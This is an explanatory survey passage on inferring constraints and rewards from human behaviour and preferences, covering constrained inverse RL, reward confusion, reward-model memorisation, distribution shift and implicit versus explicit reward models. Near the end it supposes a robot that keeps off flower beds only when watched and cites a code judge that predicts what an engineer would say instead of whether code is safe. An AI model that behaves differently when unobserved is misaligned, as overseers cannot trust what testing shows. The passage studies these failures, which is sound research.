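In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) reverse the usual problem of inferring constraints, so the learner knows the limit but not the reward. Their smallest example has two actions, which could be a courier's choice between a quiet route and a quicker, noisy one. The noisy route is worth 2 points more to couriers, and with the usual randomness in their choices, they would take it on 88% of trips without a limit. Residents allow at most 75%, so couriers take it on exactly 75%.

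A learner that ignores the limit wrongly infers a single value for the difference, $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$ points. If it includes the limit, it can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1, since a difference of 2 or 20 would also have taken the couriers up to the limit. The penalty inferred from the couriers' 3-minute detour was also only a lower bound, as is any value inferred from behaviour that stops at a limit.

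Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which makes shaping dangerous again. The earlier example had a charge for reaching the edge of the bed and a refund for leaving it. Suppose that turning into a certain alley used to take the robot to the bins, and the learned reward for that turn is −1. The estate then knocks down a wall, so the alley now leads to the edge of the bed. The robot gets there without incurring the charge but still receives the refund when it leaves. Its trip over the flowers scores −1 − 3 − 5 + 5 = −4, compared with −7 for the path, so it prefers to cross.

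They prove that a reward learned from demonstrations is guaranteed to work under slightly different dynamics and any budget only if the demonstrations determine it up to an added constant. Demonstrations alone don't determine it that precisely, so the designer has to narrow the set of candidate rewards. It is enough to choose a set in which no two candidates differ only by shaping, the known costs or a combination of the two.

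In a test on a 36-cell grid, the expert's reward lay in two cells, and limits applied to how often the expert could enter two areas. One set of candidate rewards covered only the 20 boundary cells and met the condition, while the other covered all 36 cells and did not. The table shows how far each learned policy fell short of the expert's score.

| Method | With the original limits | After lifting the limits |
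|---|---|---|
| Limits included, 20 cells | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Limits included, 36 cells | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Limits ignored, 20 cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Limits ignored, 36 cells | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner that ignored the limits and had the larger set of candidates almost matched the expert's score in the original setting, but it transferred worst of the four. The larger set let the reward absorb the effect of the limits, so the reward still discouraged the expert's preferred behaviour after the limits were removed. For the learner that included the limits, it made little difference whether the condition held. All four learners were given the expert's exact behaviour, which no real data set provides.

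### Separating aims from mistakes

Suppose a covered passage takes couriers 6 minutes, but they all believe it takes 9, so they use a 7-minute path instead. A robot that assumes people make only random errors will infer that a constraint rules out the passage, and each further trip will strengthen that inference. To avoid this error, the robot needs information about how the couriers reason as well as what they do.

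Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine a person's preferences. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Whatever policy a robot then adopts, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

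Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that it does not help here:

1. The observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing.
2. Any description of the person's reward and planner has to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
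3. A few lines of code turn the behaviour into a reward and planner that are absurd but fit perfectly, so some absurd descriptions are close to the minimum length.
4. Reversing both the true reward and the true planner takes very little extra code and leaves the behaviour unchanged.
5. The true description is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record when people go wrong and by how much.

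Preferring short descriptions therefore favours the absurd ones over the true one, and cannot distinguish the true one from its opposite. All the descriptions below predict that the couriers will keep off the flowers on the estate.

| What the couriers want | How they reason | What a competent robot with the same aims would do |
|---|---|---|
| Quick deliveries and intact flowers | Well, with some errors | Deliver quickly and spare the flowers |
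| Slow deliveries and flattened flowers | They pursue the opposite of what they want | Flatten the flowers |
| Nothing | They act the same way whatever they want | Anything |
| To take exactly the steps they take | Perfectly | Copy the couriers, mistakes included |
| To avoid exactly the steps they take | They always pick the worst option | Anything the couriers would not do |

Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true description is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. The fifth premise is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. They point out that people's biases differ in size from case to case. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will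 pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. The argument does not need this premise, because even if the true description were as short as the absurd ones, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

The best reply is that nobody has to rely on simplicity alone, and that modest assumptions about human reasoning rule out most of the table. In the common formula for choices, an option's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. Because

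$$e^{\beta r} = e^{(-\beta)(-r)},$$

a person who wants $r$ and tends to choose well is indistinguishable from one who wants $-r$ and tends to choose badly. Every method described so far assumes that $\beta$ is positive, and this alone excludes the couriers who secretly want to flatten the flowers. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that their result is "no reason for despair". They note that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that a designer could try to write down. They also point to a method that starts from random errors and then adjusts its model of the planner to fit behaviour that is wrong in a systematic way.

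It remains unclear how weak a method's assumptions about people can be. Most experiments on learning constraints use simulated people who err exactly as the method assumes, so they can't show whether the assumption holds for real people. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted online workers' choices better than partial return did. This is better evidence that the right assumption helps, but the test used only a small world with an obvious best route. For the couriers, asking how long they think the passage takes would settle the matter, provided that someone suspects a mistaken belief.

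### When something harmless stands in for the limit

Suppose every flower bed the robot encounters in training has a red fence round it. The residents care about the flowers and not the fence, so the true weight on damage, $w_d$, is still 5 per crossing. The reward model also has a weight for red fences, $w_f$, and since fences and flowers always occur together, the residents' choices determine only the sum:

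$$w_d + w_f = 5.$$

With the usual penalty on large weights, training splits the sum evenly, giving each weight 2.5. On an estate where the beds have no fences, the 3-minute shortcut is then worth 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, so the robot crosses the bed. It also makes detours of up to 2.5 minutes around red fences with nothing behind them. If a neural network detects red more easily than petals, training could put the whole 5 on $w_f$, leaving unfenced beds with no protection.

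*Causal confusion* usually means a model's reliance on a feature that accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it occurs while learning a reward. The paper cites CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of to find the coin. Those agents had the correct reward throughout training. When the reward is also learned, the confusion can arise earlier, in the learned reward itself.

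In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target; in Feeding, it brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. They recorded an expert with varying amounts of random error added and had a program label 52,326 pairs of recordings using the true reward. They then trained a reward model on these labels, and trained one policy on that model and another on the true reward.

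| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward given to the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward given to the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

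The last two rows show that the learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one in every task, so the fault was in the reward and not in the training of the policy. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the arm spun so fast that the learned reward for speed outweighed the reward for reaching the target. In Feeding, nearly all the recordings approached the patient from the front, where the distance from spoon to mouth, $|x|$, equals the signed difference, $x$. The reward model learned to reward lower values of $x$, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

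Removing irrelevant features from the Reacher model slightly improved its test accuracy as well as the policy. So, unlike the data from the estate with the red fences, the Reacher data must have contained some evidence against those features, but the model did not use it enough. In Feeding, removing irrelevant features did not help, because the position of the spoon is relevant and the model had only got its form wrong. In Itch Scratching, more data, larger models and removing irrelevant features did little to help. Results improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues gave the model a ready-made signal for whether the robot had scratched.

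When the simulated judges erred at random, in line with the Bradley-Terry model, the policies were also far worse than with perfect labels, even though test accuracy was at least as high. This is compatible with the finding that random errors add information, because that finding assumes unlimited data, with enough judgements of each pair to measure how often people err, whereas an error in a pair's only judgement just gives that pair the wrong label.

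A reward model that cannot observe a relevant feature may have only proxies to learn from. In a version of the Feeding task where the reward model could observe the food, the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time. When the reward model could not observe the food, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could have learned to carry the food safely if its learned reward had reflected spilling.

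### Length, style and the identity of the chatbot

Reward models for chatbots have many more features to confuse. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, confident wording and stock phrases as common shortcuts. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for others in two public data sets, PRISM and COMMUNITY, with about 58,000 and 137,000 preference pairs. They trained a small reward model 25 times on each, leaving every pair out of five of the runs. For each pair, they then calculated

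$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair left out}\right],$$

where $y^+$ is the answer the person preferred. A score near 0 means that the rest of the data was enough to predict the choice, or that the model could not predict it even after training on it. A high score means that the model got the pair right only by having seen it. To find out which properties of the answers went with a high score, Verhoeven and colleagues used 84 features, such as length, politeness and flattery, along with information about the users and the chatbots.

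In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 chatbots, the strongest predictor was which chatbot had written them. Nobody gave the reward model this information, so it must have inferred it from style. It favoured the chatbots that people tended to favour, which is a reasonable guess on average. When someone preferred an answer from an unpopular chatbot, the model predicted the choice badly unless it had memorised that pair. Judging the answer itself matters most in these cases, because the chatbot's popularity is misleading. Such a reward model could overlook a harmful answer written in the style of a good chatbot.

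All the answers to a given prompt in COMMUNITY came from one chatbot, so the model could not use that shortcut. It did badly there on unseen pairs from users with at most secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their English or choice of topics, but nearly all had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised traits of the group from the users' prompts and preferences.

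In both data sets, the model also memorised pairs where people strongly preferred one answer, although these should be the easiest to predict without memorising. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this, just as it kept widening the gap when the residents' choices were unanimous. For PRISM, the training objective also used the strength of each preference directly, which may explain part of the effect.

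Verhoeven and colleagues report that reward models evaluating unfamiliar pairs of answers give too much weight to length and to whether an answer does what the user asked. The bias toward compliance is the more directly relevant to unstated constraints. In most conversations, people want a chatbot to comply, so if harmful requests are rare in the data, a model can predict nearly all choices correctly by rewarding compliance. It will then reward compliance with harmful requests too.

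The evidence is indirect, since a feature can predict a reward model's errors without causing them. The features explained only 52% of the variation in how well the model predicted unseen pairs in PRISM and 38% in COMMUNITY. The main experiments used a small model, with a billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues cite other studies that replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features and often produced chatbots that were hardly any worse, which suggests that the original reward models relied heavily on such features.

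### Questions that separate the flowers from the fence

In the example with the red fences, one well-chosen comparison reveals more about the weights than a million ordinary ones. The table shows how many residents are predicted to choose the safe path over a 3-minute shortcut under three sets of weights that fit the training data equally well.

| Weights for flowers and fence | Shortcut over a fenced bed | Shortcut over an unfenced bed |
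|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 88% | 38% |
| 0 and 5 | 88% | 5% |

A question about a fenced bed gets the same answer whichever weights are right. But if one resident chooses the safe path over the unfenced bed, the weights in the top row become about 19 times as likely relative to those in the bottom row. Active learning methods look for questions like the second, whose answers depend on which weights are right. Christiano and colleagues did this by picking clips on which their reward models disagreed.

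If every bed in the existing clips has a fence, somebody has to create an unfenced one, for example by editing the fence out of a video. Such counterfactual pairs change one feature and hold the rest fixed, so whether people's choices change shows whether the feature matters. For a chatbot, the developer could pair a short answer with a padded version. But longer answers often contain more information, and if the edit adds any, the comparison no longer isolates length. The developer also has to suspect the right feature. *DynaCF* criticises many existing remedies for relying on a fixed list of shortcuts, and few people would have thought to include the users' recruitment round.

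People can also explain their choices. A resident who says "I don't want the flowers squashed" has ruled out the fence without anyone having to think of it. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter and removing the others from the model's input. They leave this for future work, but their own results show where it would fall short. Anyone asked about Feeding would correctly say that the spoon's position matters, so it would stay in the input, and the robot would still move the spoon behind the patient's head. People's accounts of their values are also not always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the answers changed with the order of the questions.

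## Learned constraints in situations unlike the training data

Asking the residents about unfenced flower beds helps only if it happens before the robot encounters one. Otherwise, the reward model has to score behaviour unlike any the residents judged. This can happen even if the robot's policy stays the same, because its surroundings, its tasks or the people around it can change.

### Prompts, responses, tasks and raters

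A chatbot's reward model learns from records that each contain a prompt $x$, two responses $y^1$ and $y^2$, and a label $z$ for the response somebody preferred. The probability of a record has three factors:

$$P(x, y^1, y^2, z) = P(x)\;P(y^1, y^2 \mid x)\;P(z \mid x, y^1, y^2).$$

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, call a change in the prompts "prompt shift" and a change in the responses to the same prompts "response shift". The way responses are judged changes when different people judge them or when the same people follow new guidelines. A new task usually changes all three.

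| What changes | Example | How it can hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or situations | The delivery robot moves to an estate with vegetable plots instead of flower beds | Nobody has judged a trip that damages vegetables |
| Responses | A chatbot gives harmful instructions in Spanish instead of English | The reward model learned to recognise the harm in other words |
| Tasks | A chatbot that answered questions starts running commands on a computer | The harm may take several steps, each of which looks harmless |
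| Raters | New tenants mind the robot passing their windows at night, which the old ones did not | The robot's trips look the same as before |

A change of raters is the hardest change to detect automatically. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not detect it, so the developer has to collect new judgements.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes two ways a learned reward can fail on a new case. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee round a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant it to keep liquids away from anything water can damage. This mistake exists from the start but does no harm until, for example, the robot carries tea over a camera. Alternatively, the robot may learn the right constraint for familiar objects but still give arbitrary scores to unfamiliar ones.

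### Why 95% accuracy can mean no constraint at all

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the response that people preferred. Take 1,000 pairs of trips, of which 50 contrast a trip that crosses the flowers with one that doesn't. A model that scores trips by speed alone might judge the other 950 pairs correctly and get all 50 of these wrong. Its accuracy is 95%, although it has learned nothing about the flowers. In general, if a share $q$ of the pairs depends on the limit,

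$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{other}} + q\,A_{\text{limit}},$$

where $A_{\text{limit}}$ is the accuracy on those pairs and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the accuracy on the rest.

Real reward models often have an accuracy of about 75%, which makes a missing limit even harder to notice. If $q$ is 1% and $A_{\text{other}}$ is 75%, a model that always respects the limit scores 75.25%, and one that always violates it scores 74.25%. On a test set of about 1,200 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.2 points, which is larger than the 1-point difference between the two models.

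A developer who wants 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of violations needs to test it on about 300 pairs that depend on the limit and find no mistakes, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. If such pairs make up 1% of ordinary data, the developer has to label about 30,000 pairs to find them. Writing the 300 pairs on purpose takes much less work, but they cover only violations that somebody has thought of.

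Even perfect accuracy on those pairs would not show that a limit still works, because a ranking does not depend on where zero is. If all of a cost model's scores were 2 lower on a new estate, it would still rank every pair correctly, but a trip over the flowers that used to score 1 would now score −1 and be allowed under a limit of 0. The reward-model accuracies in the experiments below are all pairwise, so they would not reveal such an error.

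### Confident mistakes close to the training data

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, made an early attempt to separate the effects of prompts and responses. They took a reward model that had learned to judge English summaries, then translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its success rate. A calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of 100 choices gets about 80 right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts choices into ten groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

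$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}(B_m) - \text{accuracy}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy much more than translating the source texts. In another test, even random source texts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. These results don't necessarily show robustness, because a model whose judgments depend little on the prompt will miss constraints that depend on it. For example, driving over the flowers is wrong on an ordinary delivery but right when someone is injured, and the model can distinguish the two cases only by using the request.

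LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. A few changes lowered the model's accuracy faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With many changes, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. On the translations, the model behaved as it did when about 15% of the words were changed, which is in the overconfident range. A developer who relies on low confidence as a warning would therefore miss cases that differ slightly from the training data. The results for heavily garbled text mean less because the original human label may no longer apply to it, as LeVine and colleagues acknowledge.

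They then tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with an energy score, which needs only the two rewards:

$$S = -\ln\left(e^{\hat r(x,y^1)} + e^{\hat r(x,y^2)}\right).$$

A higher score is supposed to mean a less familiar pair. Between an ordinary pair and one with translated summaries, the translated pair scored higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For translated source texts, the figure was 63%.

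The score is poorly suited to finding violations. A pair of responses with rewards of −2 each has an energy of 1.3, and a pair with rewards of 2 each has an energy of −2.7. So a familiar prompt with two bad answers looks unfamiliar, while a harmful answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly looks familiar. The Bradley-Terry loss also depends only on differences between rewards, so it does not tie their overall level to how familiar the text is.

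In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), reward models built on the LLaMA language model performed well on most of the extreme shifts in a collection of 69, partly because they gave higher scores to text that a language model assigns high probability, which is often the better answer. Tests designed to separate probability from quality revealed failures that the broader results had not shown. For example, the models often failed when the prompt offered $100 for answering incorrectly. On 6 of 15 such targeted shifts, even the better training methods did about as well as chance or worse.

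### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model takes a language model's internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers $h_{x,y}$, and multiplies it by learned weights $u$ to get a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this model and trains the chatbot itself on the comparisons. The trained chatbot nevertheless defines an implicit reward:

$$\hat r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u^\top h_{x,y}, \qquad \hat r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

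where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chatbot before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. A response gets a high reward if training has made it more likely.

Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models built on language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three data sets, then tested it on held-out data from the same source and on five other data sets. The explicit model did better in 52% of the comparisons on data from the same source and in more than 90% on the other data sets. They report that the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average across five shifted settings, and 7% lower at most. Explicit models also did better in controlled tests where the source texts changed from Reddit posts to news articles or a different chatbot wrote the responses.

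An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but never produced one. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a correct answer's probability has risen, and that probability can still be tiny. The result is evidence against the proposed explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

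Razin and colleagues trace the gap to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. They work out how one training step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the score of some other response $\bar y$, assuming that the internal representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\; h_{\bar x,\bar y}^\top\left(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\right),$$

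where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number that is larger the worse the model does on the pair. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar representation, so its score rises too.

For an implicit model, every token of $\bar y$ interacts with every token of the two training responses. Each interaction is the similarity of the two tokens' contexts times a coefficient. For the $k$-th token of $\bar y$ and the $l$-th token of a training response $v$, it is

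$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_w \pi(w \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(w \mid x, v_{<l}),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Interactions with the preferred response count positively, and those with the rejected response count negatively.

Suppose the responses are single words and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "never" 0.1 in every context. The sum of the squared probabilities is 0.30. If people prefer "yes", the coefficient for another "yes" is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its score goes up. The coefficient for "sure" is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4, so its score goes down, although it means the same thing. Both words would fill the same place in the sentence, so making one more likely takes probability from the other.

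If the rejected response was "no", the full calculation gives "sure" and "never" the same net change of −0.2, so the model still can't rank them. Razin and colleagues prove that, for all one-token responses, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training continues, because each token has its own weights and a comparison changes only the weights of the two tokens in it. An explicit model can rank the same pairs correctly if the representations separate agreement from refusal.

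With longer responses, the ranking can reverse. The negative coefficients lower the score of an agreeing paraphrase, because its contexts resemble those in the preferred response, and raise the score of a disagreeing paraphrase, because its contexts resemble those in the rejected response. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four sentences that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. The researchers let the representations change in this experiment, so the effect does not depend on the simplification in the theory.

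Results on larger data sets, averaged over six language models, were less one-sided.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
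| Maths | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models beat the explicit ones by ten points when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, so we can't conclude that explicit models are always safer in new situations. Razin and colleagues don't explain why the implicit models did better. For an unstated constraint, though, new wording is more worrying than a new subject, because people who want a harmful answer can easily rephrase a request or ask for the reply in another style. A limit tied to particular words won't cover a harmful reply that uses different ones.

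### When the data set and the raters change together

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied how reward models trained on one data set perform on another with the same broad purpose. They focused on weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They also trained the larger models on each data set's original labels, which shows the effect of changing the data set alone. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three data sets about harmlessness.

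| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scores 24 points lower on Anthropic's data than on its own, but only about 8 of those points reflect the move. The other 17 or so reflect pairs that are harder or less consistently labelled, since even a model trained on Anthropic's data reaches only 72.5% there. A change of data set doesn't always do harm, as both models trained on other data sets judged the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs better than the model trained on them.

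These data sets differ in their prompts, the source of their responses and what the raters counted as harmful. Le and colleagues say their results can't separate these causes. The cause matters to a developer because a model that misjudges unfamiliar text needs a technical fix, while one that applies the old raters' idea of harm needs new labels.

Their remedy, called ANCHOR, tries to preserve what the larger model knew before training. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the new one for drifting away from it:

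$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}} \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_t$ is the internal representation at token $t$ of a response, a vector of length $d$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The penalty applies to both responses in each pair. It is based on the idea that training on one data set replaces broadly useful features with ones specific to that data set.

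Across all moves between data sets, the usual weak-to-strong method fell an average of 6.4 points short of a model trained on the target data set's own labels. ANCHOR reduced this gap to 5.5 points, but models trained on the source data set's original labels, rather than weak ones, had a gap of 5.2 points. ANCHOR thus cut the extra loss caused by weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but did not reduce the loss from changing data sets. For the Llama models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, ANCHOR raised accuracy from 64.2% to 65.0% on Anthropic's data and from 79.2% to 81.6% on RAIL.

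In one case, a model trained with ANCHOR was less accurate on a new data set than the small model that had labelled its training data (56.8% against 59.4%). Stronger anchoring didn't help, and at the strongest setting accuracy fell to 54.3% on the new data set and from 76.1% to 73.3% on the source data. Anchoring also can't teach a model a limit that is absent from the source data.

### Testing the trained chatbot

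Accuracy on preference pairs does not show what a chatbot will write. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two open-weight language models on preferences from one domain and examined their answers in another. For safety, they trained on requests about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm. They scored safety as the share of answers that an automatic moderation service did not flag.

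| Model | Training | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.4% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO, reward model trained on cybercrime | 43.9% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO, reward model trained on synthetic violence data | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | KTO on cybercrime | 74.5% | 76.5% |

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs.

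Karouzos and colleagues conclude that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not transfer to violence, based on Llama's weak results after supervised training on cybercrime. The evidence for this is weak because, in the GRPO run, the safety score rose by only 5.5 points on cybercrime itself and 6.6 on violence, so the model had learned little that could transfer. OLMo gives a better test because KTO raised its score by 38.6 points on cybercrime. Its score on violence rose by 28.3 points, which suggests that much of the limit did carry over. Both tests only measured transfer from cybercrime to violence, though, and a limit might not transfer the other way.

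The synthetic data came from pseudo-labelling, in which a larger "teacher" model answers prompts from the new domain and training treats its answer as better than the original one. This nearly solves the problem by removing the shift, but the developer has to know the new domain in advance, and the chatbot copies the teacher's limits. In summarisation, pseudo-labelling also made the output monotonous. About 10% of the summaries followed a single template that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of those from models trained on the original data.

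A smaller drop in performance between domains does not always mean better performance in the new one. When Llama moved from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries dropped from 89.9% to 58.1%, while GRPO's dropped from 62.6% to 58.8%. The two did about equally well on news, and GRPO's drop was smaller mainly because it did worse on Reddit posts. For a constraint, the number of violations in the new domain matters more than the change from the old one.

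Karouzos and colleagues also found a case where the result depended on the judge's instructions. Models trained on answers to engineering questions seemed to do just as well on cooking questions. But when the researchers told the judge, itself a language model, to penalise answers written in an engineer's style, those models' win rates fell by 3 to 4 points. The answers had not changed, so the earlier win rates had not fully reflected a problem of style that cooks might care about.

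### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues an aim its developers did not intend. This differs from incompetence, such as a robot that cannot steer on gravel. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to judge whether pieces of code are safe. Even if every training label is correct, the model may learn to predict what a human engineer would say instead of whether the code is safe. The two aims give the same answers as long as the engineer is right, but different answers when someone hides a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, which is when a safety check is most needed.

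A policy can also contain several rules and switch between them. Suppose a robot keeps off flower beds when a resident is watching and takes a shortcut across them when nobody is. If residents watched every training trip, its record is perfect, and further testing under the same conditions will not expose the second rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) demonstrates failures to generalise using mixtures of policies that depend on a condition. To test a learned constraint, a developer therefore has to vary the test conditions as well as the number of trips.

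### Translating a new case into a familiar one

Amin and colleagues leave the learned reward alone and change what it sees. First, a language model compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary behaviour in the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and describes the intent that explains the difference. For the coffee and the laptop, the description might be "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When new objects appear, the language model decides which familiar object each one corresponds to under that intent. The robot then scores a new trajectory $\xi'$ by

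$$\tilde R(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R_\theta\left(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\right),$$

where $\hat\omega$ is the inferred intent, $f_{\hat\omega}$ replaces new objects with familiar ones, and $R_\theta$ is the original reward. Tea near a camera becomes coffee near a laptop, so the robot keeps them apart without further training. Positions and movements stay as they are.

A robot that matches new objects to familiar ones by appearance or name can choose the wrong object. Suppose someone has shown it how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A dish scrubber looks more like a paintbrush than modelling clay does, and the word "toothbrush" is more similar to "paintbrush", but the clay is the right match only because the person intends to pack art supplies. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT, which matches objects by intent, chose better behaviour than methods based on appearance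 or language similarity. It also worked on a real robot arm.

GIFT's weak point for constraints is that it treats objects the language model considers irrelevant as distractors, so misjudging an object can remove its protection altogether. If the intent is described as avoiding liquids near electronics, a handwritten notebook would count as a distractor, even though its owner wouldn't want tea spilled on it. A description that is too broad makes the robot avoid harmless things. The robot also gives a new object the same penalty as the familiar object it is matched to. If vegetable plots count as flower beds, the penalty for crossing one is 5 points even if the residents depend on the vegetables for food.

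### From chat to other languages, tools and long tasks

In the translation experiments, reward models trained in English lost some accuracy in French, Spanish and German but remained well above chance. These languages are closely related to English and common in language models' training data, so accuracy may fall further in other languages. The experiments also measured average accuracy on general preferences, which, as the arithmetic above shows, is weak evidence of whether a model has learned a particular limit.

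The language-model experiments by Lin, Razin, Le, Karouzos and their colleagues all score written responses, so they do not test whether a limit learned in chat still holds when the model acts through tools. Moving from chat to tool use changes the text at least as much as paraphrasing does. A chatbot may have learned to refuse a request to wipe someone's files, but a command that deletes a folder shares almost no words with that refusal or with the harmful answers people rejected.

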